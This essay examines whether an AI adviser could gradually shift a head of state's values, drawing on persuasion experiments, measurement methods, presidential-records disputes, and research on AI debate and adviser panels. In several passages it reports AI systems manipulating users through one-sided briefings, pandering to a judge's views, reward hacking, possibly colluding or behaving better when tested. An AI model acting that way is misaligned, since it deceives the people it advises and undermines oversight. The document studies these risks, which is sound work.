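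These trials support the part of the flattering adviser story in which the president's reliance rises, but not the part in which her values then change, because none of them measured how much people cared about things like liberty. The closest evidence that an AI's influence builds up over time concerns judgement. Wise and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated contact with a slightly biased AI made people increasingly biased, while contact with an accurate one made them more accurate.

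### From volunteers to heads of state

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers, not rulers. Little depended on their answers, and many had probably never thought about the policy they were asked about. A president has thought about surveillance for years, has made promises to voters about it, and has staff who will argue with her. Prior knowledge gave some protection. In the tests that compared AI with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and an AI might have no advantage over a minister whom the president has trusted for decades.

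In other ways, the experiments probably understate what an adviser could do. The AI had a few minutes with participants, who could read whatever they liked afterwards. An AI advising a president would have years, and it would choose much of what she read between conversations. If it kept giving her new cases of foiled bombings, the effect of one conversation might not fade before the next.

Most of the measures were also self-reports. People can change their answers to please a researcher, or sincerely report a change that never affects what they do. This is less of a concern for the opinions that persisted for months, the donations, and the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, many of which had real payoffs. But donating a few pence has much lower stakes than signing a detention order.

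The models tested in these experiments are already out of date. Wise and colleagues used versions of GPT-4. The study by Shi and colleagues and the one that tested AI against expert humans used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be more persuasive, but probably not by writing more. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which would take most people around seven of the 14 minutes to read. A stronger model would have to choose its arguments better, and no experiment has shown how much more persuasive that would make it.

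### The experiment that could decide

The sceptics and their opponents predict different effects over years of use and after it ends. A decisive experiment would therefore have to run for years and keep tracking participants after they lost their AI advisers. It should also involve people who hold power, such as mayors, legislators and senior officials.

Researchers would randomly assign participants to work with an AI adviser that leaned towards security, one that leaned towards liberty, or no AI adviser. For two years, they would regularly ask all participants to make the same trade-offs between liberty and security, waiting at least a day after anyone had last used an adviser so as not to count shifts that fade within minutes. They would also test participants' beliefs about crime and policing, because a change of mind about the facts could otherwise look like a change in values. After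 two years they would remove the advisers, and six months later they would ask about the trade-offs once more.

The table shows what they might find among people who start with a weight of 70 on liberty, if the security-leaning adviser pushes them 0.6 points a month.

| Share of the change that fades each month | After 6 months | After 2 years | 6 months after losing the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
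| 2% | 66.6 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| 10% | 67.2 | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| 17% | 67.6 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| 50% | 68.8 | 68.8 | 70.0 |

After six months, the highest and lowest figures differ by only about two points, which noise in a questionnaire could easily hide. After two years, they differ by ten. The final column is a second test, because people whose values had really drifted would stay near 60, while the others would be most of the way back to 70. If the group without an adviser had also moved towards security, the researchers would know that age or events had caused the shift.

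Such a study would be expensive. It would need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. Many would drop out. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people in their four-week trial and could use the results of only 981. At that rate, each group would have to start with about a thousand officials.

It would also be wrong to give officials a slanted adviser without telling them, since their decisions affect other people. The researchers could warn everyone about the slant, but the warning might weaken the effect they were trying to measure, as it did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Judging by those experiments, they could also disclose the direction of the slant without weakening the effect much more. If officials who knew all this still drifted apart over two years, and stayed apart after losing their advisers,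 the sceptics would have few objections left. If they didn't, the sceptics' opponents could still argue that a president who had never been warned would have drifted.

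## How a change in a ruler's values could be detected and traced to the adviser

A trial with hundreds of officials could show whether AI advisers change people's values in general, but it couldn't show whether one particular president has changed, or why. Anyone who suspects her adviser has to show first that her values have changed, for example that she cares less about liberty than she used to, which takes years of careful measurement. They then have to show that the adviser caused the change, which takes some way of estimating what her values would be without it.

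### How long it takes to notice

An examiner could estimate the weight the invented president gives liberty by describing imaginary bills and asking which ones she would sign. She couldn't state the weight herself, because people don't think in such numbers. Suppose each bill reduces liberty and increases security by stated amounts. With a weight of 70 on liberty, she signs only if the gain in security is more than 70/30, or about 2.3 times, the loss of liberty. After two years, when her weight has fallen to 58.5, she signs if the gain is more than about 1.4 times the loss. The examiner can vary the ratio until she hesitates and calculate her weight from that. Because each question states the bill's effects, a change in her beliefs about crime shouldn't affect her answers much.

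Her answers would still be imprecise. Suppose a reading typically misses her true weight by 5 points, so that on her first day she might hesitate at any ratio between about 1.9 and 3. The examiner takes a reading on her first day and every three months after that, and fits a straight line through the results. To judge whether the line's slope could be an accident, he compares it with its standard error, which is

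5 / √(sum of squared distances of the reading dates from their average, in years)

A common rule is to take a slope seriously once it is more than twice its standard error. With eight readings, the line falls by 5.9 points a year on average, but the standard error is 3.1, so the fall could easily be noise. With the ninth reading, at the end of her second year, the line falls by 5.75 points a year and the standard error drops to 2.6, so the decline passes the threshold for the first time. By then her weight has moved nearly two-fifths of the way from its first-day value to the adviser's lean.

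These are averages, and an unlucky run of readings could hide the decline for longer. The decline has about a 59% chance of passing the threshold at the ninth reading, and that chance reaches 80% after two and a half years. The table shows how the result depends on the quality of the readings.

| Readings | Decline first passes the threshold after | Weight on liberty by then | Share of the gap closed |
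|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, error of 5 points | 1 year 4 months | 61.7 | 28% |
| Quarterly, error of 5 points | 2 years | 58.5 | 38% |
| Quarterly, error of 5 points, half of it carried over | 2 years 6 months | 56.4 | 45% |
| Quarterly, error of 10 points | 3 years 6 months | 52.8 | 57% |

All the rows except the third assume that the error in one reading is unrelated to the error in the next. Real errors would probably be related. A war might make her more cautious for a year, or she might remember her last answers and repeat them. In the third row, half of each error carries over to the next reading, which delays detection by six months. More of the error would carry over between monthly readings, because her mood changes less in a month than in a quarter.

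Taking more measurements doesn't correct an error that grows steadily in one direction. If the president gradually came to understand "liberty" more narrowly, her ratings of it would fall even if she still cared as much about everything she used to mean by the word.

The last row may be the most realistic, because people's answers in the Dutch value surveys matched only loosely from one survey to the next. Even in that row, the warning comes more than a year before she first signs the surveillance bill in her fifty-fifth month. But at any one test, about 2% of presidents whose values hadn't changed would also show a decline this steep, so an examiner who tested every quarter for eight years would have many chances to accuse an innocent adviser.

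### Questionnaires and speeches

Psychologists already have questionnaires for tracking people's values over time. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose using them to measure how chatbots affect their users, much as a medical trial measures the effects of a drug. They think this is necessary because persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one.

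Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that volunteers for long studies aren't typical. Both problems would be worse with a head of state. A leaked answer could lose her an election, so she might keep giving the pro-privacy answers her voters expect long after her own views had changed. She might also refuse to take part.

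Political psychologists have long analysed public statements to study leaders who would never fill in a questionnaire. One method, operational code analysis, grew out of Nathan Leites's work on the Soviet leadership in the early 1950s. In 1969 Alexander George reorganised it as a set of questions about a leader's beliefs, such as whether politics is mainly about harmony or conflict and how best to pursue one's goals. Later researchers turned it into a counting procedure. A coder or computer program finds the verbs in a speech that describe the actions of the leader and of others, and scores each one on a scale from punishing, through threatening and opposing, to supporting, promising and rewarding.

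One of the resulting measures is the share of others' actions that the leader describes as cooperative, minus the share described as hostile. If 60 of the 100 verbs a leader uses for others' actions are cooperative and 40 are hostile, the score is +0.2. If the split later becomes 45 to 55, the score falls to −0.1, which suggests that the leader now sees the world as more hostile. In 2008, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon used the method to track George W. Bush's beliefs from his time as governor of Texas into his second term as president, and found that they changed markedly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

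That study shows that researchers can track a president for years without his cooperation. But the method mainly measures beliefs about other people's intentions and about which tactics work. Bush could have come to see the world as more dangerous while still caring about the same things. A coder could instead count how often the invented president justifies her decisions by appealing to liberty or to security. That would measure her values more closely, although politicians also choose their justifications to suit the audience.

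An adviser that drafts her speeches would make either count unreliable. If it wrote its own preference for security into the drafts, her speeches would shift towards security in her first month, when her weight on liberty had fallen by only six tenths of a point. The adviser could also hide a real change by still writing tributes to privacy in the style of her campaign after the president had stopped caring about it. Human speechwriters cause the same difficulty, so researchers often compare a leader's prepared speeches with unscripted remarks.

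If the president's speech drafts shifted as soon as the adviser arrived, and her answers at press conferences drifted towards them over the next few years, that would be some evidence that she was absorbing the adviser's outlook. But she might only be repeating lines she had read aloud many times. Software that estimates a speaker's values from a transcript doesn't solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts unless researchers have carefully validated them.

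### Recording her reasons

Even perfect readings of a ruler's values would not show why they changed, because a ranking records what someone prefers but not the reason. If her weight on liberty fell from 70 to 58.5, the readings would be the same whether she had thought hard about victims of bombings or her briefings had left out the victims of the police.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a record of someone's preferences doesn't show the reasons behind them. If a person puts career before relationships, the record is the same whether they are ambitious or have given in to social pressure. Such a record also can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from an arbitrary change of taste. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but Edelman and colleagues point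 out that someone must first decide what counts as well informed, and preferences alone can't determine that.

Proponents of "thick models of value" propose recording what a person cares about, why it matters to her, and how it relates to other things she values. They hope such records would help distinguish a change the person would endorse after further reflection from one caused by outside pressure or manipulation. They think writing values down as ordinary text isn't enough, because a sentence such as "liberty matters" could be a considered principle or a slogan.

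On her first day, a president might record that she values privacy because people stop criticising a government that is watching them. If she signs a surveillance bill in her fifth year, an examiner could ask what she now thinks of that reason. If she said she had studied countries with similar laws and found that their citizens criticised the government as freely as before, the change would look like reconsideration. If she had no answer, or was surprised to learn that she had ever held the view, it would look more like drift.

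Asking a ruler what happened to her old reason is better than asking whether she approves of her new values, because she can approve of them without being able to explain the change. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so a gap in her memory proves little. A capable adviser could also give her a polished answer for every reason on her list, which would make the record look like careful reflection. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. A government could at least begin with something simple, such as a yearly interview about her reasons, conducted by an archivist who keeps it from the adviser.

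### Ruling out other causes

A proven change in a ruler's values might have nothing to do with the adviser. People tend to care somewhat more about security as they age, and a president who reads about terrorism every morning might come to care more about it no matter who writes the briefing.

One check is to compare her with similar leaders who don't use the adviser. Suppose ten of them lost 4 points on average over the same two years in which she lost 11.5. The adviser might have caused the 7.5-point difference. But if changes over two years typically vary by 6 points from one leader to another, a difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in four, even with perfect measurements. There are also few heads of government to compare, and those who choose an AI adviser may already be the ones who worry most about security.

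Another check is to take the adviser away for a while. If it was pulling her towards 40, the decline should stop, even if her old values don't return. The examiner would have to compare the slope with the adviser to the slope without it. After two years of quarterly readings in each condition, each slope has a standard error of 2.6 points a year, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.7. If the decline stopped completely, the slope would change by 5.75 points a year, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference. A summer break of a few weeks would therefore reveal almost nothing about a single president, but researchers could learn something by giving many officials breaks at random times and combining the results.

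### Testing a copy of the adviser

A copy of the adviser is much easier to study than a ruler. Examiners could have it advise hundreds of simulated rulers, played by another language model, and measure how the simulated rulers' values change. Mitchell and colleagues list simulated users as one of the three main ways to study long relationships between people and AI.

Suppose 400 simulated presidents all start with a weight of 70 and respond to the adviser as the invented president does. After one simulated month, their average reading has a standard error of 5/√400, or 0.25 points, and the expected fall of 0.6 points is 2.4 times that. A lean that takes two years to show up in one person could therefore show up in a month's worth of simulated briefings, which a computer might produce in an afternoon. The examiners could also start some rulers at 20. These rulers should come to care more about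 liberty if the adviser pulls towards 40, but less if it favours security. The examiners could check for pandering by varying only what the adviser knows about a ruler's hopes and expectations, as Egorov and Sonin's test does.

A weakness of testing the adviser on simulated rulers is that nobody knows how closely the reactions of the language model playing them resemble those of a politician with thirty years' experience. The adviser might also behave better if it recognised the test. Suppliers replace their systems often, so the version that advised a ruler in her second year may be gone by her sixth unless somebody kept a copy.

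A test of this kind can show that the adviser pushes people in a certain direction, but not that it changed the president's values. If the copy leans towards 40, and the president's values began moving towards 40 when the adviser arrived, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A copy with no detectable lean would be strong evidence that the adviser did not cause the change, unless the adviser behaved differently with her than the copy did with the simulated rulers.

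### What conversation logs can show

The logs of her conversations could fill part of the gap between what the adviser tends to do and what it did to her. The largest attempt to find such influence in real conversations is Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They used software that protects users' privacy to classify 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The software looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

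- It could leave the user with distorted beliefs about reality.
- The user could hand over moral judgements to the chatbot.
- The user could hand over decisions or actions that ought to express the user's own values.

The second is closest to the president's case. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The person knows the forest is ecologically important, but the conversation pressures them, without their noticing, to accept that economic needs should come first. In the real conversations, the chatbot sometimes acted as a moral judge, calling people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them.

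The most common severe problem, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe problems with moral judgements were rarer still. All these problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why, since the mix of users giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than average.

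The low rates are reassuring about ordinary use, but they are a poor guide to slow influence on one person. A president who consulted her adviser three times a day would have almost 8,800 conversations in eight years. At the rate for ordinary users, fewer than nine of them would be severe cases of the most common type. Her weight on liberty could fall to 44 without a single severe case, because the adviser would only need to choose slightly one-sided news each morning. The software would have nothing to flag, because she would never ask the adviser for a moral judgement.

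In most cases, the study also measured potential rather than actual harm, because transcripts seldom include what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards. A few users did come back to say they regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations without following users from one to the next, so they couldn't test their suspicion that small distortions compound over time.

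Examiners with a president's complete logs could link her conversations across years and compare them with the quarterly readings. They could then check, for example, whether the weight she gave liberty fell faster after months in which the briefings were more one-sided. A correlation would not by itself prove that the adviser had changed her values, because a wave of bombings would make the briefings more alarming and the president more cautious even if the adviser had reported everything fairly.

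### The fight over the White House's chatbot records

All of this depends on somebody keeping the logs, which is already in dispute in the United States. On October 28, 2026, after Time reported on Trump's long session with Grok, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, wrote to the president about his use of chatbots (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They said that any questions he or his staff asked a chatbot as part of their official duties, and any answers they received, belong to the United States and must by law be preserved. They named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

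House Judiciary Democrats argued in the letter that a chatbot's designers can adjust it to suit their own commercial or political aims, so a president who consults one may be influenced by people nobody elected. Their main example was Musk's effort in 2025 to stop Grok giving "politically correct" answers, after which it praised Hitler. That episode was crude enough to be widely noticed, but a slight bias in a private briefing would be far harder to spot, which strengthens the case for keeping the records.

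The congressmen asked for a briefing by November 11. Cortellessa (2026) noted in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that they would be in line to chair the Judiciary and Oversight committees if the Democrats won the House in the November elections. As chairs they could issue subpoenas, which they cannot do as members of the minority. The White House did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, but The Korea Times reported that an official had told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires.

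That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the administration also maintains that the law is invalid. The Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal, makes a president's official papers public property. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared it unconstitutional. The following month a federal judge, John Bates, disagreed and ordered most White House staff to keep complying. But CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* reports that his order doesn't cover the president or the vice president. According to The Daily Record (2026), Bates added that staff must keep anything the president creates and passes to them.

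If a president asks a chatbot a question alone and tells nobody, the order may therefore not protect the exchange. Those private conversations are probably where an adviser would most influence what a ruler cares about. The administration's appeal reached a court in Washington on October 16. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, reported that the judges sharply questioned the claim that the papers belong to Trump. The case could go to the Supreme Court, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

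The administration has argued in court that keeping so many records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but a president might stop asking it awkward questions if she knew her rivals would one day read them. This is a drawback of keeping the records, because she ought to ask some of those questions, such as whether a policy she has championed is failing.

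Even if the Democrats won completely, most of the work of detecting a change in a ruler's values and tracing it to the adviser would remain. Under the Act, most papers go to the National Archives when an administration ends, which suits historians but is too late to warn anyone. An archive would also need the record of unused documents that Niu proposes, the hidden instructions the supplier gave the chatbot, and a working copy of each version of the chatbot.

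### Acting on a finding she doesn't mind

If the examiners proved in the president's sixth year that the adviser had caused nearly all of the 23-point fall in the weight she gives to liberty, she would probably react as she did to the engineer and keep the adviser. Her staff take orders from her, so they can't easily act against the adviser.

The company that built the adviser could remove the lean in its next update. There would be little to object to if the president agreed to this, but if the company did it without telling her, it would be privately deciding what a head of state should hear. An update designed to bring her back to 70 would be worse, because it would covertly change her values a second time.

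A court or an independent commission could order a president to give up her adviser. But her enemies would want to control any body that could declare her views not her own, and they could use its false alarms against her. A president who had honestly changed her mind about surveillance might have to prove that the adviser hadn't changed it for her. It is hard to see how she could, since neither she nor anyone else can observe what she would have believed without the adviser. A commission that could only publish its findings and require a replacement adviser would be less dangerous than one that could reverse her decisions.

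Publication would at least inform the voters, who can vote against her without first settling whether she still governs. They are entitled to reject her new views on surveillance wherever those came from. The speed of detection matters a great deal for informing them in time. With quarterly readings and an error of 5 points, the decline appears two years before she stands for re-election. With an error of 10 points, it appears only six months before, which leaves little time to investigate the cause.

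In her second term she no longer needs the voters, and the decision passes to parliament. Parliament can protect people's privacy without proving anything about her mind, by no longer sending her the surveillance bill. But this parliament has passed the bill every year since she took office, and its members may be glad that she finally supports it.

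## Whether several competing advisers would protect a ruler

Proving that an adviser has changed a ruler's values could take years, and by then she might not mind the change. It would be better to prevent it, and one proposal is to give her several advisers that argue against one another. If a security-minded adviser omitted from her briefing the man the police had held by mistake, a rival would have good reason to mention him.

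### Multiple advocacy

Presidents have tried this with human advisers. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, argued that a president should turn the conflicts inside his government into a balanced debate, a system he called multiple advocacy. He didn't expect the balance to arise by itself. The president would have to do three things:

- make sure that somebody argues for each serious option
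- compensate for differences in the advocates' resources
- spot breakdowns in the process and correct them before they affect his choice.

AI would make it much easier for a government to run one adviser for every option and give them all the same information, computing power and page limit. It is harder to ensure that someone notices the assumptions all the advisers share, such as that there will be a surveillance law of some kind. Critics of George doubted that a presidential aide would have enough standing to do this job. If an AI system did it, that system would decide which arguments reached the president, which is much of the power that the debate was meant to take away from a single adviser.

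Thirty years later, the review *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) found that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly to support a firm conclusion. Avoidable errors are also a different problem from a slow change in what a president cares about.

### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

It seems to matter whether the advocates believe what they say. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who are asked to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with what she believed was a group. She learned that two other members agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some sessions, another member argued for a high payment and seemed either to believe in it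 or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The researchers had scripted the same arguments for both.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter again helped more than the devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what he was arguing. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

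An AI adviser instructed to argue for liberty is a devil's advocate, and a president who knows this may treat its arguments as an exercise. An adviser whose training makes it lean towards a weight of 90 on liberty is closer to a sincere dissenter. That lean might therefore be useful if she has two advisers, though it would be a defect if she had only one.

### Which way the advisers lean

In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analyze a decision maker who hears two experts in turn. Both experts know the facts, but each wants something different from what she wants and may mislead her. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if their biases point in the same direction, but it always helps if they point in opposite directions.

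Suppose the president must decide how many extra guards to post at railway stations, in steps of ten. Given her values, the right number is 50, but only her advisers know this. The security adviser wants 56 guards and the liberty adviser wants 44.

| Guards she posts | Distance from the security adviser's wish | Distance from the liberty adviser's wish |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 4 |
| 50 | 6 | 6 |
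| 60 | 4 | 16 |

If she simply took the security adviser's word, it would say 60. Suppose instead that she accepts its number unless the liberty adviser then names one at least 20 lower, in which case she accepts the lower number. If the security adviser says 60, the liberty adviser will answer 40, which is 16 away from the number the security adviser wants. The security adviser does better to say 50, which is only 6 away. The liberty adviser then has no reason to object, because it would have to name 30 or less, which is further than 50 from the 44 it wants.

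The rule fails if the second adviser also wants 56. The first says 60, and the second could object but is content.

Opposed advisers don't always give her the whole truth either. If the right number of guards is zero, the security adviser can safely say 10, because there can't be 20 fewer guards than that. Krishna and Morgan show that full honesty is impossible when each expert speaks only once, but that opposed experts may reveal everything in a longer debate with rebuttals.

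A ruler with competing advisers also needs to know which way each one leans. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement models a person who consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. The biased experts imitate the honest ones so that she will stop consulting others, so she can be worse off when there are more experts or when consulting them gets easier. A president with ten chatbots on her phone is in a similar position.

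### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their first test used images of handwritten digits that the judge, a simple AI, couldn't see. A truthful debater and a lying one took turns revealing six pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the truthful debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels.

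*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later results were less clear. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, however, that judges in these experiments were more accurate with two opposed advisers than with one, at least when the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

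Two newer studies asked people for their answers before and after hearing from AI advisers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with strong opinions about COVID-19 to judge disputed claims about it. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known scientific developments, and arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

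| Study | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19 claims) | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues (little-known science) | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

These gains are real, but every question had only two possible answers, so guessing would give the right answer half the time. In the COVID-19 study, when a lone adviser argued for a falsehood, people who had begun with the right answer still had it afterwards in only 49% of sessions.

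AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A busy president who let a cheap model listen to the debate and report the winner might therefore lose the benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

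Competition can also reward the wrong skills. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by having it play both solver and critic before a weaker AI judge. The solver learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, and adding one made this much less common. But in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which the judge favored, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. A president's AI advisers would probably need a similar limit, since AI systems also seem to persuade people mainly by writing more than humans can.

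### When the dispute is about values

All these tests measured success by counting correct answers. A claim about masks is true or false, and the debater defending the truth can point to a study. But the question of how much liberty matters compared with security has no correct answer of this kind. Two honest advisers could agree on every fact about the surveillance bill and still give the president opposite recommendations, and nobody could mark the president's decision as correct or incorrect.

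When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they already wondered whether it could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and whether people might simply believe what they wanted to hear.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four AI models' views on 145 questions involving moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They then told each model that the judge leaned the other way and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they defended their original view.

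A ruler's AI advisers may all take her side if they can choose which side to argue, but assigning sides makes them devil's advocates, who may argue less persuasively for a position their training disposes them against. Choosing models that already disagree, and not telling them what the ruler thinks, would avoid both problems for a while, but an adviser that talks to her every day will soon work out her views.

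The AI judge in that experiment picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its prior views strongly influenced its decisions. That would be a poor result for a method of finding the truth. It is more welcome for a ruler who wants to avoid drifting, since the arguments mostly didn't change the judge's view, but it wouldn't help a ruler who ought to change her mind.

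Debate among advisers can still protect a ruler's values indirectly. If a briefing left out a wrongful detention, a rival adviser that found the omission could prove it, because the omission is a matter of fact. Competition should therefore work better against one-sided news than against a bad moral argument.

### A panel has a lean of its own

Suppose the president has two advisers, one leaning towards 40 and the other towards 90, and each moves her weight on liberty 1% of the distance towards its own position every month. Together they move her 2% of the way towards 65, the midpoint. She ends her eighth year at 65.7 and vetoes the surveillance bill every time. If both advisers leaned towards 40, she would end at 44.3, just as she did with one adviser.

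But the opposed advisers would also bring a president who took office at 90 down to 68.6, and one who took office at 50 up to 62.8. By the source test, the panel decides the policy, because all three presidents end up close together whatever values they brought to office. Whoever picks the advisers therefore sets the midpoint that presidents move toward, and this influence is harder to recognise than a single adviser's bias because a midpoint looks fair.

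The calculation assumes that she listens to both advisers equally, but rulers, like other people, may prefer advisers who agree with them. The table shows what happens if she listens only to the adviser whose position is closer to her own, and that adviser then moves her by the full 2% a month.

| Weight on first day | After 8 years, hearing both equally | After 8 years, hearing only the closer adviser |
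|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64.3 | 42.9 |
| 70 | 65.7 | 87.1 |

Competition between advisers protects a ruler only if something makes her hear the advisers she doesn't like. Two presidents who began ten points apart end up 44 points apart, even though each had access to the full range of advice. Each would probably say she had chosen the adviser with the better arguments.

### Advisers that agree too much

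Advisers from different companies may still share a lean, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. *SLMJury* (2026) shows what this does to panels of small AI judges. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the leading judges made mostly the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of *K* judges is ρ (rho), a panel is only as good as

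*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

Using advisers built on different models helps somewhat. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges built from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Panels of copies of one model didn't improve. When three copies had to agree, the one in the minority changed its answer more than half the time. A government would therefore gain very little from using five copies of the same model as separate advisers.

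Advisers might also collude, as Rushing assumed misaligned AIs might. Kenton and colleagues' training game gives the critic whatever share of the reward the solver loses, so the two can't both gain from a deal over a single question. But a president's advisers would work together on hundreds of questions. The liberty adviser could stop objecting to extra guards if the security adviser stopped objecting to shorter prison sentences. The rule about guards would then fail, because it relies on the liberty adviser answering 40 whenever it hears 60.

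Too much disagreement also causes problems. An adviser can block a change by prolonging the argument, even without winning it. The 2018 proposal acknowledged that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. A ruler who hears every claim contradicted might stop believing her advisers and rely on instinct or an old friend instead. There is also no time for three rounds of debate during a possible missile attack.

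One remedy is to keep the exchange short. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate, and that rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that rebuttals should matter, but the experts in it set out to mislead, whereas Elasky's AI models argued for whatever they judged correct. For ordinary decisions, a recommendation and one critique from a different supplier may be enough.

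### Why insecure rulers prefer loyal advisers

Competing advisers can protect a ruler only if she is willing to keep capable people around her who disagree with her, and many rulers are not. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why a dictator might deliberately appoint mediocre ministers. A competent vizier is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, which makes him more dangerous to the ruler.

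Suppose half of all plots against a dictator would succeed with the vizier's help and half would fail anyway. The vizier gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 15 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing extra for staying loyal. A mediocre vizier can't tell which plots will succeed. He would lose 2.5 on average if he joined them all, so he stays loyal. A competent vizier joins only the plots that will succeed. Raising the penalty from 15 to 150 wouldn't stop him, because a fallen dictator can't punish anybody. Vulnerable rulers therefore have the most reason to give up competence for loyalty.

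Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist, says this was the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. He and two colleagues are working on another, in which the right-hand man can try to take the ruler's place.

An AI that obeyed every order would seem to remove an insecure ruler's trade-off between brilliant advisers and loyal ones, because no plotter could bribe it. She could then dismiss the human ministers she had never trusted. But those ministers are also the people most likely to refuse an order or tell her something unwelcome, so the governments that most needed competing advisers would be the first to lose them.

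A clever vizier endangers a ruler's throne, and a ruler who relied on an AI instead would still face a trade-off between skill and safety. She can't easily verify that the AI is loyal to her and not to the company that built it. Even if it is, the skill that makes it useful also makes it better at influencing her, which endangers the values she brought to the throne. A mediocre adviser would be safer in both cases, but a ruler who fears being overthrown has little reason to notice the danger to her values, because nobody is trying to remove her.

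### Safeguards the ruler doesn't choose

A ruler may stop listening to advisers she dislikes, so some protection has to come from arrangements she can't change alone. A cap on her reliance or a reset of the adviser's memory also has to be something she can't cancel alone.

Human counsellors with fixed terms might offer some protection. Suppose parliament appoints a council whose members serve staggered two-year terms, use the same AI adviser as the president, and drift at the same rate. Each arrives with a weight of 70 on liberty and leaves at 58.5, so the council's average stays near 64 while the president falls to 44. By her eighth year, the council would find her views surprising. Shorter terms would keep the average higher but leave counsellors with less experience. The arrangement stops working if new counsellors arrive already changed by years of using the same AI at home. The president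 can also ignore the council's advice.

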